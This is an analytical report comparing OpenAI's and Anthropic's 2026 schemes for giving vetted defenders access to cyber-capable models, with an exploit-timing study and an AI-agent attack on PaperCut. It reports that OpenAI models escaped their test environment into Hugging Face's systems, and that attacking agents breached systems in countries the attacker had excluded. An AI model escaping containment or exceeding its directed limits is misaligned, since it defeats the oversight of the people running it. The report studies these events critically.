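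This is a good argument for early safeguards, but also for caution about wide access, because users may later find abilities that the company missed when it decided whom to admit. In April, OpenAI was confident that its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for a broad release of its current models, and it expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful models. OpenAI's post included no test results to support this. Five weeks later, Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview.

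An incident that summer gave some support to the more cautious view. During internal tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident did not show that the public safeguards had failed, but a company that underestimates a model's abilities may also underestimate the checks the model needs.

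### What controlled acceleration requires

OpenAI's "controlled acceleration" is a middle way between open release and access for a small chosen group. Under this plan, checks get stricter as a model becomes more capable or more permissive, so a model that is no more capable than the public version still requires stricter checks if it refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI assigns access according to trust, the needs of the user's work and the likely benefit to defence. The scale runs from people securing a personal project to organisations that can protect many others. As access increases, users may have to verify their identity, make legal declarations, meet security standards, report abuse and accept monitoring. Honesty is not enough for the highest tiers, because someone could steal the account of a well-meaning company with poor security.

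OpenAI can also restrict access if the risk rises. It can block more requests, lower a user's quota, require the user to log in again, move the user to a lower tier or remove access altogether. Unlike the maker of an open-weight model, OpenAI has these options because its model runs on servers that it controls. Removing access prevents further use, but an attacker who already has a working exploit can keep it.

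### Four routes to defenders

The plan's first pillar, which bears most directly on the dispute, describes four ways to extend Trusted Access for Cyber.

**Government.** OpenAI promised to open the programme to federal, state and local defenders, with technical support suited to their work. It aimed to help protect public health systems, emergency services and benefit payments as well as national security. This was a change from mid-April, when GPT-5.4-Cyber was not available to US government agencies, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*. A week later OpenAI was demonstrating the model to federal staff, and a source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers.

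OpenAI had an easier path into government than Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards. Anthropic still had some access, as the National Security Agency was testing its Mythos Preview. The plan's emphasis on government suited OpenAI commercially as well as strategically. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement the company signed in September to offer discounts to every level of American government.

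**Large industry.** In industry, OpenAI gave priority to companies whose work can protect thousands or millions of other people, such as cloud providers, security firms and the makers of widely used software components. Project Glasswing had similar reasoning behind it and some of the same participants. OpenAI put finance first among the sectors. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined by 16 April. Eight were banks or other large financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase, which was also a Glasswing partner.

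The list is hard to reconcile with Baker's remark about the Fortune 50. OpenAI's defence is that such firms protect many customers and that their experience will help it open the programme to others. In its May post, OpenAI also made an argument about the patch gap that Anthropic's case lacked. It explained that security firms can protect customers who have not yet installed a patch by filtering out attacks before they reach the vulnerable system. In the clinic example, a filter could be in place months before the maintenance weekend and block any account that requested thousands of test results in a row, though it would probably miss someone who looked up a single neighbour.

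OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, schools, water utilities and municipalities couldn't operate these models even if they had access. It intends to reach them through intermediaries, including companies that manage other organisations' security, industry associations, large security vendors and programmes supported by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For example, a company that monitors the networks of 200 utilities could use the model for all of them, and OpenAI would have to vet only that company.

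This is probably the most realistic part of the plan, since small utilities usually lack people with the time and skill to act on what a model finds. But a thief who took over the intermediary's account might get a permissive model together with information about 200 utilities. OpenAI would also know less about the systems being tested than if each utility applied for itself. On 14 April, it had warned that it might limit permissive models on third-party platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why.

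The plan does not specify who would pay. A utility that can't afford a security company gains nothing from that company's access to a better model. OpenAI had already committed $10 million in credits to cyber defence, a tenth of what Anthropic offered its partners. The first four recipients it named were specialist security companies, whose work might help small utilities only indirectly. OpenAI addressed funding more seriously in September, when it announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

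**Allied countries.** OpenAI said that it would extend access "over time" to trusted democratic allies, because many critical systems cross borders. It named no countries in the plan, although it had begun briefing the Five Eyes governments the week before. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* inferred that American agencies might come first. The extension to allies later included NATO, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November.

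An emphasis on allies makes sense for an American national defence plan, but it fits less well with the principle that nobody should centrally decide who may defend themselves. A hospital in a country that is not allied with the United States may run the same software as one in Ohio and face the same criminals, and OpenAI did not explain how that country's government could take part.

### What OpenAI promised and what it asked of others

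Most of OpenAI's requests are in the second pillar, on coordination. It asked governments to help it check its account of the threat, share information about attackers faster and identify the sectors where the models would do the most good. It also suggested that government lead a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could exchange warnings, and offered to work through the channels that governments already use for cyber defence.

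Other AI companies would share signs of misuse through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support. Sharing would help because an attacker banned by OpenAI could open an account with a competitor, which might otherwise have to detect the misuse from scratch. OpenAI had said in an earlier post that it expected cyber misuse to be possible with any leading model. The plan doesn't say what the companies would have to share, or how soon.

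None of these requests involved new legal duties. By October, OpenAI wanted governments to require AI developers, the services that run their models and even users to secure the systems they control, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. These proposals went well beyond the April plan, though OpenAI presented them as building on it.

The third pillar is mostly promises about OpenAI's own security, though it also promises support for open-source maintainers. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without OpenAI's monitoring. The company said it was tightening access to sensitive systems, watching for employees who misuse their positions and asking outside organisations to test its defences. This part of the plan dealt with people who might steal or copy a model. It did not cover the danger of a model breaking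 out of a test by itself, as happened in the Hugging Face incident a few months later.

In the fourth pillar, OpenAI promised to monitor how people use its models after giving them access. Automated filters would look for abuse as it happened. Analysts could later compare activity with information about known attackers, which might reveal a stolen account that had passed all the original checks. OpenAI asked customers who do a lot of security work to help it understand what misuse looks like in their field. It also wanted users of the more permissive models to accept closer monitoring as a condition of access.

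That condition may be hard to meet for some of the defenders OpenAI most wants to reach. Some customers use zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. A government department working on secret systems could have good reasons to insist on it. OpenAI said in April that it might limit the use of permissive models under this arrangement, so a defender may have to choose between privacy and the more useful model.

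The fifth pillar is for the general public. OpenAI promised better security for ChatGPT accounts and more help with scams, and asked nothing of government or other companies. People were already sending ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam. These measures may well prevent a lot of harm, but they have little to do with the disagreement over Mythos Preview, because a chatbot doesn't need to be able to write an exploit to warn someone about a fake invoice.

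### An urgent plan with few numbers

The plan describes an urgent threat but contains very little evidence of how large it is. OpenAI refers to recent ransomware, attacks on infrastructure and activity by foreign states, but it doesn't name the incidents, say how many involved AI, or estimate how much faster attackers have become. The plan's two main statistics, the scam messages and ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, describe the use of OpenAI's own product.

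The absence of figures matters because the harm from a delay depends on how much AI has sped up attacks. If it has made them only slightly faster, a few more months of careful testing would do defenders little harm. But if attackers can now exploit a new flaw before most organisations have read about it, the same delay could be very harmful. Attackers will not wait in either case, so that statement alone doesn't show how harmful a delay would be.

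OpenAI's best answer is in the second pillar, where it asks governments to help validate both the immediate threat and the longer-term risk of foreign competitors catching up. This is a reasonable way to improve the evidence, because no single company sees all attacks and intelligence agencies have information that OpenAI lacks. By asking for this help, OpenAI also admits that it chose its policy before it had all the evidence.

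The plan has no admission targets either. In its 14 April post, OpenAI promised to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams but gave no date. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI hoped to help 50 water utilities or 5,000, so it would be hard to say later that the small-provider route had failed. The only deadlines are promises to expand the programme and introduce new account protections "in the coming days".

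OpenAI could reply that admission targets would press it to approve applicants too quickly. In May it wrote that wider access required more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. It expected access to grow as those checks improved. That order is sensible, but it made the breadth of the programme depend on technology that OpenAI was still developing. Even without such targets, OpenAI could have published how many small utilities had applied and how many it had admitted.

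### If the checks make mistakes

The claim that risk depends on the user is plausible only to the extent that OpenAI can tell users apart. OpenAI acknowledged in February that it can be hard to tell from a request whether someone intends defence or harm. Identity checks let it rely partly on who the person is, rather than only on the request. They can confirm that an applicant works for a real security firm, but not what that employee will do next month or who will be using the account.

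A broad programme needs a lower error rate than a narrow one to admit the same number of attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that one approved user in a thousand is an attacker whom the checks have missed. A programme with 50 users would probably have none, while one with 5,000 would have about five. The real difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes is smaller, because Anthropic's partners are organisations with many staff.

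OpenAI's tiers partly address this problem, because most of the 5,000 would not have the most permissive model. Monitoring might also catch some of the five before they did much damage. If similar help is available elsewhere, an attacker gains little by getting into the programme, while thousands of legitimate users gain every day. On OpenAI's assumptions, the benefit to those users could justify a few mistakes.

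The last of these replies depends on how strong the model is. An attacker mistakenly given access to the first GPT-5.5-Cyber would have met fewer refusals but gained little extra skill. The same mistake with a model far more capable than the public ones would be much more serious. OpenAI expected to have such models before long. In the 14 April post, it wrote that future models would "rapidly exceed" the best specialised ones of the day and would need more extensive defences.

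## How the two access schemes compare

In April 2026, Anthropic picked about 50 organisations to use its strongest model, while OpenAI invited thousands of people to apply for more permissive versions of its own. By December, both companies took applications from most kinds of defender and had separate tiers for everyday defence and for authorised attacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, introduced two tiers under the company's newer brand, Daybreak: Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) followed on 6 October with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

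| Feature | Anthropic, April | Anthropic, December | OpenAI, April | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 50 organisations | About 200 by June, then open applications | A target of thousands of people and hundreds of teams | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September |
| Restricted model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Specialised models in Red (GPT-5.6-Cyber in August) |
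| Who can get it | Chosen partners; open-source maintainers could apply | Verified organisations and individuals, with blocks that depend on the tier | Vetted members of the top tier | Approved organisations |
| Small organisations | Patches from partners | Defense Access, security firms' services, on-site help | A plan to work through intermediaries | Subsidised access, partner products, a training pilot |
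| Governments | Talks with US officials | Government teams apply like anyone else | Briefings and a promise of access | Blue for every verified US government body, at half price |
| Subsidy | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | A further $35 million in credits | $10 million in credits | A further $1 billion |

### How many got in

At its April launch, Anthropic named eleven outside partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June it invited about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. The total of about 200 slightly overstates how many organisations could use the model in early June, because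 each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours suppliers, because a company whose control software runs in thousands of waterworks might meet it, but a waterworks that serves one town would not.

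OpenAI's April figures were targets. By 3 September, it counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The number of organisations is probably lower, because one company may have several workspaces. The total is about ten times the number of Glasswing partners, but the access is not equivalent. OpenAI's total combines Blue and Red, whereas every Glasswing partner could use Mythos Preview with no cyber blocks.

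Anthropic had meant to expand access beyond 200. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In October it opened all three tiers to applications and began moving Glasswing members to Specialized Access, the top tier.

Anthropic still limits how many people in each organisation can use the more permissive tiers. The maximum is 75 in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, according to its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access has no default limit. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users.

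### What each tier unlocks

Ordinary customers can already use Claude to review code and repair known flaws, but Anthropic blocks work that looks more like an attack. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, it redirected some high-risk cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter might also catch some legitimate security work.

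Professionals who ran into such blocks could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free and limited to the Opus and Sonnet models, so participants got fewer refusals but no access to Mythos. All three tiers have included Mythos since October and its latest version, Mythos 5.2, since November.

In the clinic example, a member of the software company's security team with Defense Access could ask the model to confirm that the missing check is a real vulnerability. An in-house tester with Red Team Access could have it write the exploit and stage a break-in. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to send each other money. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify for it, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure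 operators to use Defense Access. Extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage are forbidden in every tier.

OpenAI's Blue tier covers scanning code, checking patches and analysing malicious software. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, without the system-level cyber guardrails. The Red tier added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for advanced work such as finding zero-days and testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses to look for weak points in live production systems.

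Both companies have measured how much more each tier allows. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the results. OpenAI built its own benchmark of advanced cyber requests, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) gives the scores.

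| Level of access | Anthropic: tasks not blocked | OpenAI: requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 0 of 50 | 1.5% |
| Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | 4 of 50 | 2% |
| Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | 50 of 50 | 95% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, since a model can accept a task and then fail at it. With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards, so the other 16 were presumably too hard for it.

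The middle row is surprising because, on these tests, a member of either lower tier meets almost as many refusals as the general public. The lower tiers can still be useful, because the tests seem to concentrate on advanced work, while Blue and Defense Access are meant for jobs like analysing malicious software. But OpenAI can admit thousands of people to Blue at fairly low risk partly because Blue gives them so little extra help with attacks. The 2% figure is also hard to reconcile with Axios' description of Blue as free of system-level guardrails, unless the model's own training still makes it refuse.

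In early May, OpenAI was mostly limiting who could use a more permissive model, while Anthropic was limiting who could use a more capable one. That distinction weakened on 22 June, when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this version both more capable and more permissive. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The gain is small, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, was now reserving some extra capability for approved users.

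### The suspension in June

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the US government issued an export control directive against both models. Anthropic described the directive in its notice as an order to suspend all access to them. Axios reported a narrower restriction in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), published on 23 June, saying that Anthropic could not let foreign nationals use its models. Both descriptions could be right, because a company that can't check every user's nationality might have to switch a model off for everyone.

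The government's reasons were unclear even at the time. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber without similar trouble, although it scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%. Anyone could use Fable 5, whereas only verified defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. That may explain the different treatment, but it doesn't account for the order against Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Axios also mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration played a part.

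Access had resumed by 21 August, when Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 scans to business customers. The notice did not name Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners may have kept access to the older model throughout. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced that it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. In late June, the gap between the two programmes was wider than the companies' own policies alone would have made it.

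### Reaching small organisations

Both companies rely heavily on security firms to reach organisations that couldn't run these models themselves. In June OpenAI let vendors such as CrowdStrike, Sophos and Fortinet build its models into their products, and by September its partners had announced more than 35 products and services. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, partners can use either Blue or Red for this, depending on their needs.

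Anthropic took a similar approach two months later. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches but does not let the customer give the model other instructions. Only Enterprise plan customers could use the product. Anthropic also began working with security companies that wanted to put Mythos 5 into their own tools.

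Anthropic's rules for companies that manage security for others are fairly strict. If a firm manages security for 200 water utilities, for example, its approval for the Cyber Verification Program covers work on its own systems, and it must apply again before using Claude on a utility's systems. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. Once approved, the firm's staff can use Claude for the utilities and give them finished reports or repaired code. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

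OpenAI has also approached the utilities directly. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. In September it announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies, to train defenders in local government and water systems. The same week it held its second meeting for utility companies. The participants came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half of the US population. This suggests that many were large, so the meeting is weak evidence that OpenAI was reaching small utilities.

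On 8 October Anthropic (2026) started a programme of its own for power grids, water systems and transport networks, as part of its Anthropic Cyber Mission. Operators get models, threat research and on-site engineers. An engineer is probably more useful to a short-staffed utility than access to a model, but Anthropic can't send one to every town.

### Terms for governments

OpenAI made an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for American federal agencies. Under the agreement, which runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI waives its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and charges half price for usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same terms.

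OpenAI also promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, again at half price. A county government, for example, has to prove little more than its identity to qualify. This is the clearest case of OpenAI replacing individual judgement with a general rule, as it said in April it wanted to do. Government teams can also request Red, but they pay the standard rate. On 23 September OpenAI announced that it would offer Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure.

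Anthropic has no blanket approval of this kind. A government team that wants Red Team Access must name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a past test report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

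The companies also differ over military and police work. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. OpenAI names defence and law enforcement organisations among those already using Daybreak.

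### What it costs

Glasswing partners were to pay for Mythos Preview by the token once their credits ran out. Enterprise customers who scan their code with Mythos 5 pay for tokens under their existing plan, with no extra fee. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, bringing its announced support, including the credits and donations from April, to $139 million.

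OpenAI's commitment comes to just over $1 billion, about seven times Anthropic's. Very little of either sum is cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* (2026) describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The credit costs OpenAI only what it spends running the models. A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may have to start paying when the credit runs out.

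OpenAI wants defenders to use the whole amount within six months, by early March 2027. That is ambitious, because 10,000 organisations would each have to use $100,000 worth, and OpenAI had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces when it made the offer. The teams it wants to help also have the fewest people to act on what a model finds. The amount of credit they use will be a better measure of the programme than the amount offered.

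### Five defenders, in April and now

The effect of these changes depends on who is applying. The table compares what five invented defenders could each get at the end of April with what each can get in December.

| Defender | Anthropic, April | OpenAI, April | Anthropic, December | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Mythos Preview, if chosen | GPT-5.4-Cyber, if vetted | Defense Access for most staff, Red Team Access for testers | Blue, and Red if approved |
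| State agency | Public models | A new promise of access | Defense or Red Team Access | Blue at half price, Red on request |
| Small water utility | Public models and partners' patches | An application, or help through an intermediary | Defense Access, perhaps on-site help | Subsidised Blue, perhaps training |
| Independent researcher | Public models | Fewer refusals after an identity check | Defense Access only | Blue, if approved |
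| Open-source maintainer | A chance to apply for Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals after an identity check | Defense Access and free scans | Subsidised access and help with repairs |

The first version of the Cyber Verification Program also dates from about April, so some of these defenders may have been able to get fewer refusals from Anthropic's public models as well.

In April, a large bank could use Mythos Preview only if Anthropic chose to give it access. JPMorganChase had access, but a competitor of the same size could only ask for it, and Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying. That competitor can now apply. To get access for its in-house testers, it needs evidence of a serious security programme, a named team, and proof of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but is taking longer because demand is high. The target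 for Defense Access is two days.

At the end of April, the state agency had little more than OpenAI's new commitment to admit state governments. It has since gained more certainty than any other defender in the table, because it can now count on access to Blue at a known price once OpenAI has verified it.

**The water utility.** Anthropic lists infrastructure operators among the intended users of Defense Access. The utility must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. OpenAI said in August that it would require hardware security keys from September. The rules are sensible, but a utility with no security staff may struggle to follow them and would find the model even harder to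 use. It would probably be better off working with a security firm that has access.

In April OpenAI verified individuals using a photo of a government ID. Anthropic now does much the same, and may also ask for a selfie. A researcher working alone on Anthropic's Pro plan can then buy usage credits to use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest cyber model. But they can't use it to help develop exploits, because Anthropic allows that only through Red Team Access, which is for organisations. OpenAI also describes its Red tier as being for approved organisations, though in April its top tier was open to some vetted researchers.

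For open-source maintainers, Anthropic arguably made the better offer in April, since they could apply for Mythos Preview itself. They can now also sign up for OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans their projects with Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI's equivalent is Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to help maintainers fix flaws. More than 30 projects had joined it by late June, including curl and the programming languages Go and Python.

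### The charge of inconsistency

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". At the end of the month, he announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". Critics accused OpenAI of doing what Altman had just mocked, because it was describing serious dangers and giving a powerful cyber model to a select group.

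The charge of inconsistency fits only one of Altman's two complaints about Anthropic. He had joked about selling bomb shelters only to customers whom Anthropic picked, and OpenAI was now picking customers too, at least for the first round. His other complaint was that Anthropic was using fear to sell a product. A company can object to a competitor's advertising and still restrict its own product without contradicting itself.

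OpenAI defends its scheme partly by saying that the criteria are open, since anyone can apply and the company judges applicants by rules instead of drawing up a list. It had taken this position before the dispute, writing on 16 April that cyber capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Keeping the most permissive model for the most trusted users follows from that. But OpenAI's April announcement did not set out the rules for the top tier, so a rejected applicant would have had trouble telling whether the company had applied rules or made a private choice. Anthropic's current help page is much more explicit and even specifies the certificates that a tester can submit.

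The other, more convincing part of the defence is that OpenAI had released its general model, GPT-5.5, to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. So the public could use a model of roughly similar ability for everything that OpenAI's safeguards allowed, while people outside Anthropic's programme couldn't use Mythos Preview at all.

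The drawback of that defence is that the closer GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview, the more OpenAI was relying on its safeguards to stop the public from using those skills. Anthropic did not think anyone's safeguards were good enough for that. Altman's joke was inconsistent with OpenAI's policy, although the policy itself was in line with the company's published principles.

### Principle, size and timing

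Much of the difference between the two schemes in April came from timing. Anthropic had a model well ahead of those on sale and no safeguards it trusted. OpenAI had a two-month-old access programme and a less capable specialised model to offer through it.

OpenAI acted more like Anthropic in early August, when it delayed its next model, Astra, after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. By 10 September it was offering GPT-6 Astra to government employees. Anthropic waited longer, taking nine weeks to get from Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class and six months to open direct use of Mythos to applicants in general.

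OpenAI admitted far more people than Anthropic, but the totals overstate the difference, because for advanced work OpenAI's large lower tier is hardly more permissive than the public model. The fairest comparison would be between the Glasswing partners and the members of Daybreak Red. OpenAI's total of 2,000 is only an upper limit on the number of Daybreak Red members.

In April the two companies also disagreed on principle. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted that OpenAI emphasised checking who used its models, so a defender who passed the checks should get the tools. Anthropic chose defenders by how many people their repairs would protect, so it could turn away an honest and competent defender whose repairs would protect too few. Anthropic largely gave up this rule in October. The disagreement remains mostly in Anthropic's top tier, its caution about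 military and police customers, and OpenAI's automatic approval of American governments for Blue.

Size and timing therefore seem to explain more of the difference than principle does. The difference still affected small utilities, which could apply to OpenAI's programme in April but had to wait until October to apply to use a Mythos model themselves.

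## Whether AI-driven attacks leave defenders less time

A small utility that waits six months for a Mythos model is at greater risk if attackers are getting faster in the meantime. Help Net Security headlined its article on OpenAI's plan "Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing", which is the outlet's own wording. The closest phrase in the plan is "a limited window of time to get it right", which refers to the period in which the United States and its allies can turn their lead in AI into better defences. The plan has no measurements of attackers' speed, so evidence on whether they are getting faster has to come from other sources.

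Defenders could have less time if attackers get faster at turning patches into exploits, doing damage after breaking in, or starting to use new AI abilities. A hospital can respond to faster exploits by installing patches sooner, and to faster damage by watching its network more closely. It can do very little about how soon criminals get a new AI ability, but AI companies may be able to delay that by restricting access.

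### From patch to exploit

In 2018, attackers began using a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch became available, according to figures from Google's researchers in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2024 they began an average of one day before the patch, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before.

The average combines zero-days and N-days, so a negative value doesn't mean patching is pointless. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 10 days after theirs, the average is about −7 days, even though anyone who patched the last two within a week was protected against those attacks. More zero-day attacks can lower the average even if attackers get no faster at developing exploits from patches.

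Most of the fall also came too early for AI to explain it. The average was already negative in 2024, and even in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit unaided. Kutscher (2026) does not think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025. That report, *M-Trends 2026*, summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that year by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Mandiant's cases are not a random sample, but its staff were well placed to notice a large change.

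Google, however, counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with monthly rates of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. One month is a small sample, but 22 is a lot given that the yearly totals had been fairly stable, at 100, 78 and 90 from 2023 to 2025 according to SecurityWeek. The count does not show how many of these flaws attackers found with AI.

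Installing patches faster helps against N-days but not against zero-days, which were Project Glasswing's main concern. In June, Anthropic tested how quickly defenders now need to patch.

### Anthropic's N-day study

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models real patches and timed how long the models took to develop exploits from them. The models ran without safeguards or internet access.

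They chose 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 flaws in the core of Windows. For each Firefox patch, the model received the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the repair. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so for each Windows flaw the model received the program files from before and after the patch, Microsoft's public notice, and the output of standard tools for reading and comparing such files. An attacker could have all of this on the day of the patch.

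Each model had three attempts at each flaw. It first had to cause a crash, which proved it had found the right flaw, and then build a working exploit.

| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger them | 12 minutes for the first, about 3 hours for all | 31 minutes for the first, under 6 hours for all |
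| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time or cost of the exploits | Just under an hour for the first, about 12 hours for all | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |
| Exploits by the next-best model, Opus 4.8 | 2 | None |

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it.

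Even careful defenders would often patch too late if attackers could build exploits this quickly. Mozilla publishes code changes before it releases the updated browser, and for these patches the gap was typically 19 days. In one case, Mythos Preview would have produced an exploit 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

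Organisations that can't install every patch at once often start with the flaws that attackers seem most likely to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Ratings based on what human researchers find difficult may therefore be a poor guide to which patches can wait.

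The study has several limits. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has a limited account on the machine, so they would speed up the later stages of an attack rather than the break-in. The times come from the fastest of three attempts. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

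The study's results don't fully support its conclusion that one person with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview produced only eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, and experts had built the test environment. The study does make a strong case that writing an exploit from a patch no longer has to take weeks of expert work. In June, few people outside the Glasswing partners had a model that could do this for Windows, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview.

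### The PaperCut attack

By the end of August, an attacker had done something similar with a much more widely available model. On Thursday 27 August, PaperCut, whose software schools and offices use to manage printers, published a notice about two flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the events that followed.

On the Monday, a probably Russian-speaking attacker started from an empty folder and broke into an organisation in Australia just under four hours later. The main campaign began the next morning. It reached 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday afternoon the attacker had broken into at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems were in education, probably because so many of PaperCut's customers are.

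AI agents did most of the work. They compared the old and new versions of the software, wrote and tested exploits, built a tool for finding targets, and ran hundreds of sessions against the victims. A person directed them, and at one point the software prompted for permission to continue. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into systems in several of them, including nine systems in South Africa. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by Blackpoint Cyber, another security firm, describes files from the campaign that support the main points of this timeline.

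The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The attack is the best evidence so far for OpenAI's claim that attackers can do real harm without the most advanced models, although it came four months after the plan. PaperCut was probably a much easier target than Windows or Firefox, so the attack does not show that DeepSeek's model could match Mythos Preview.

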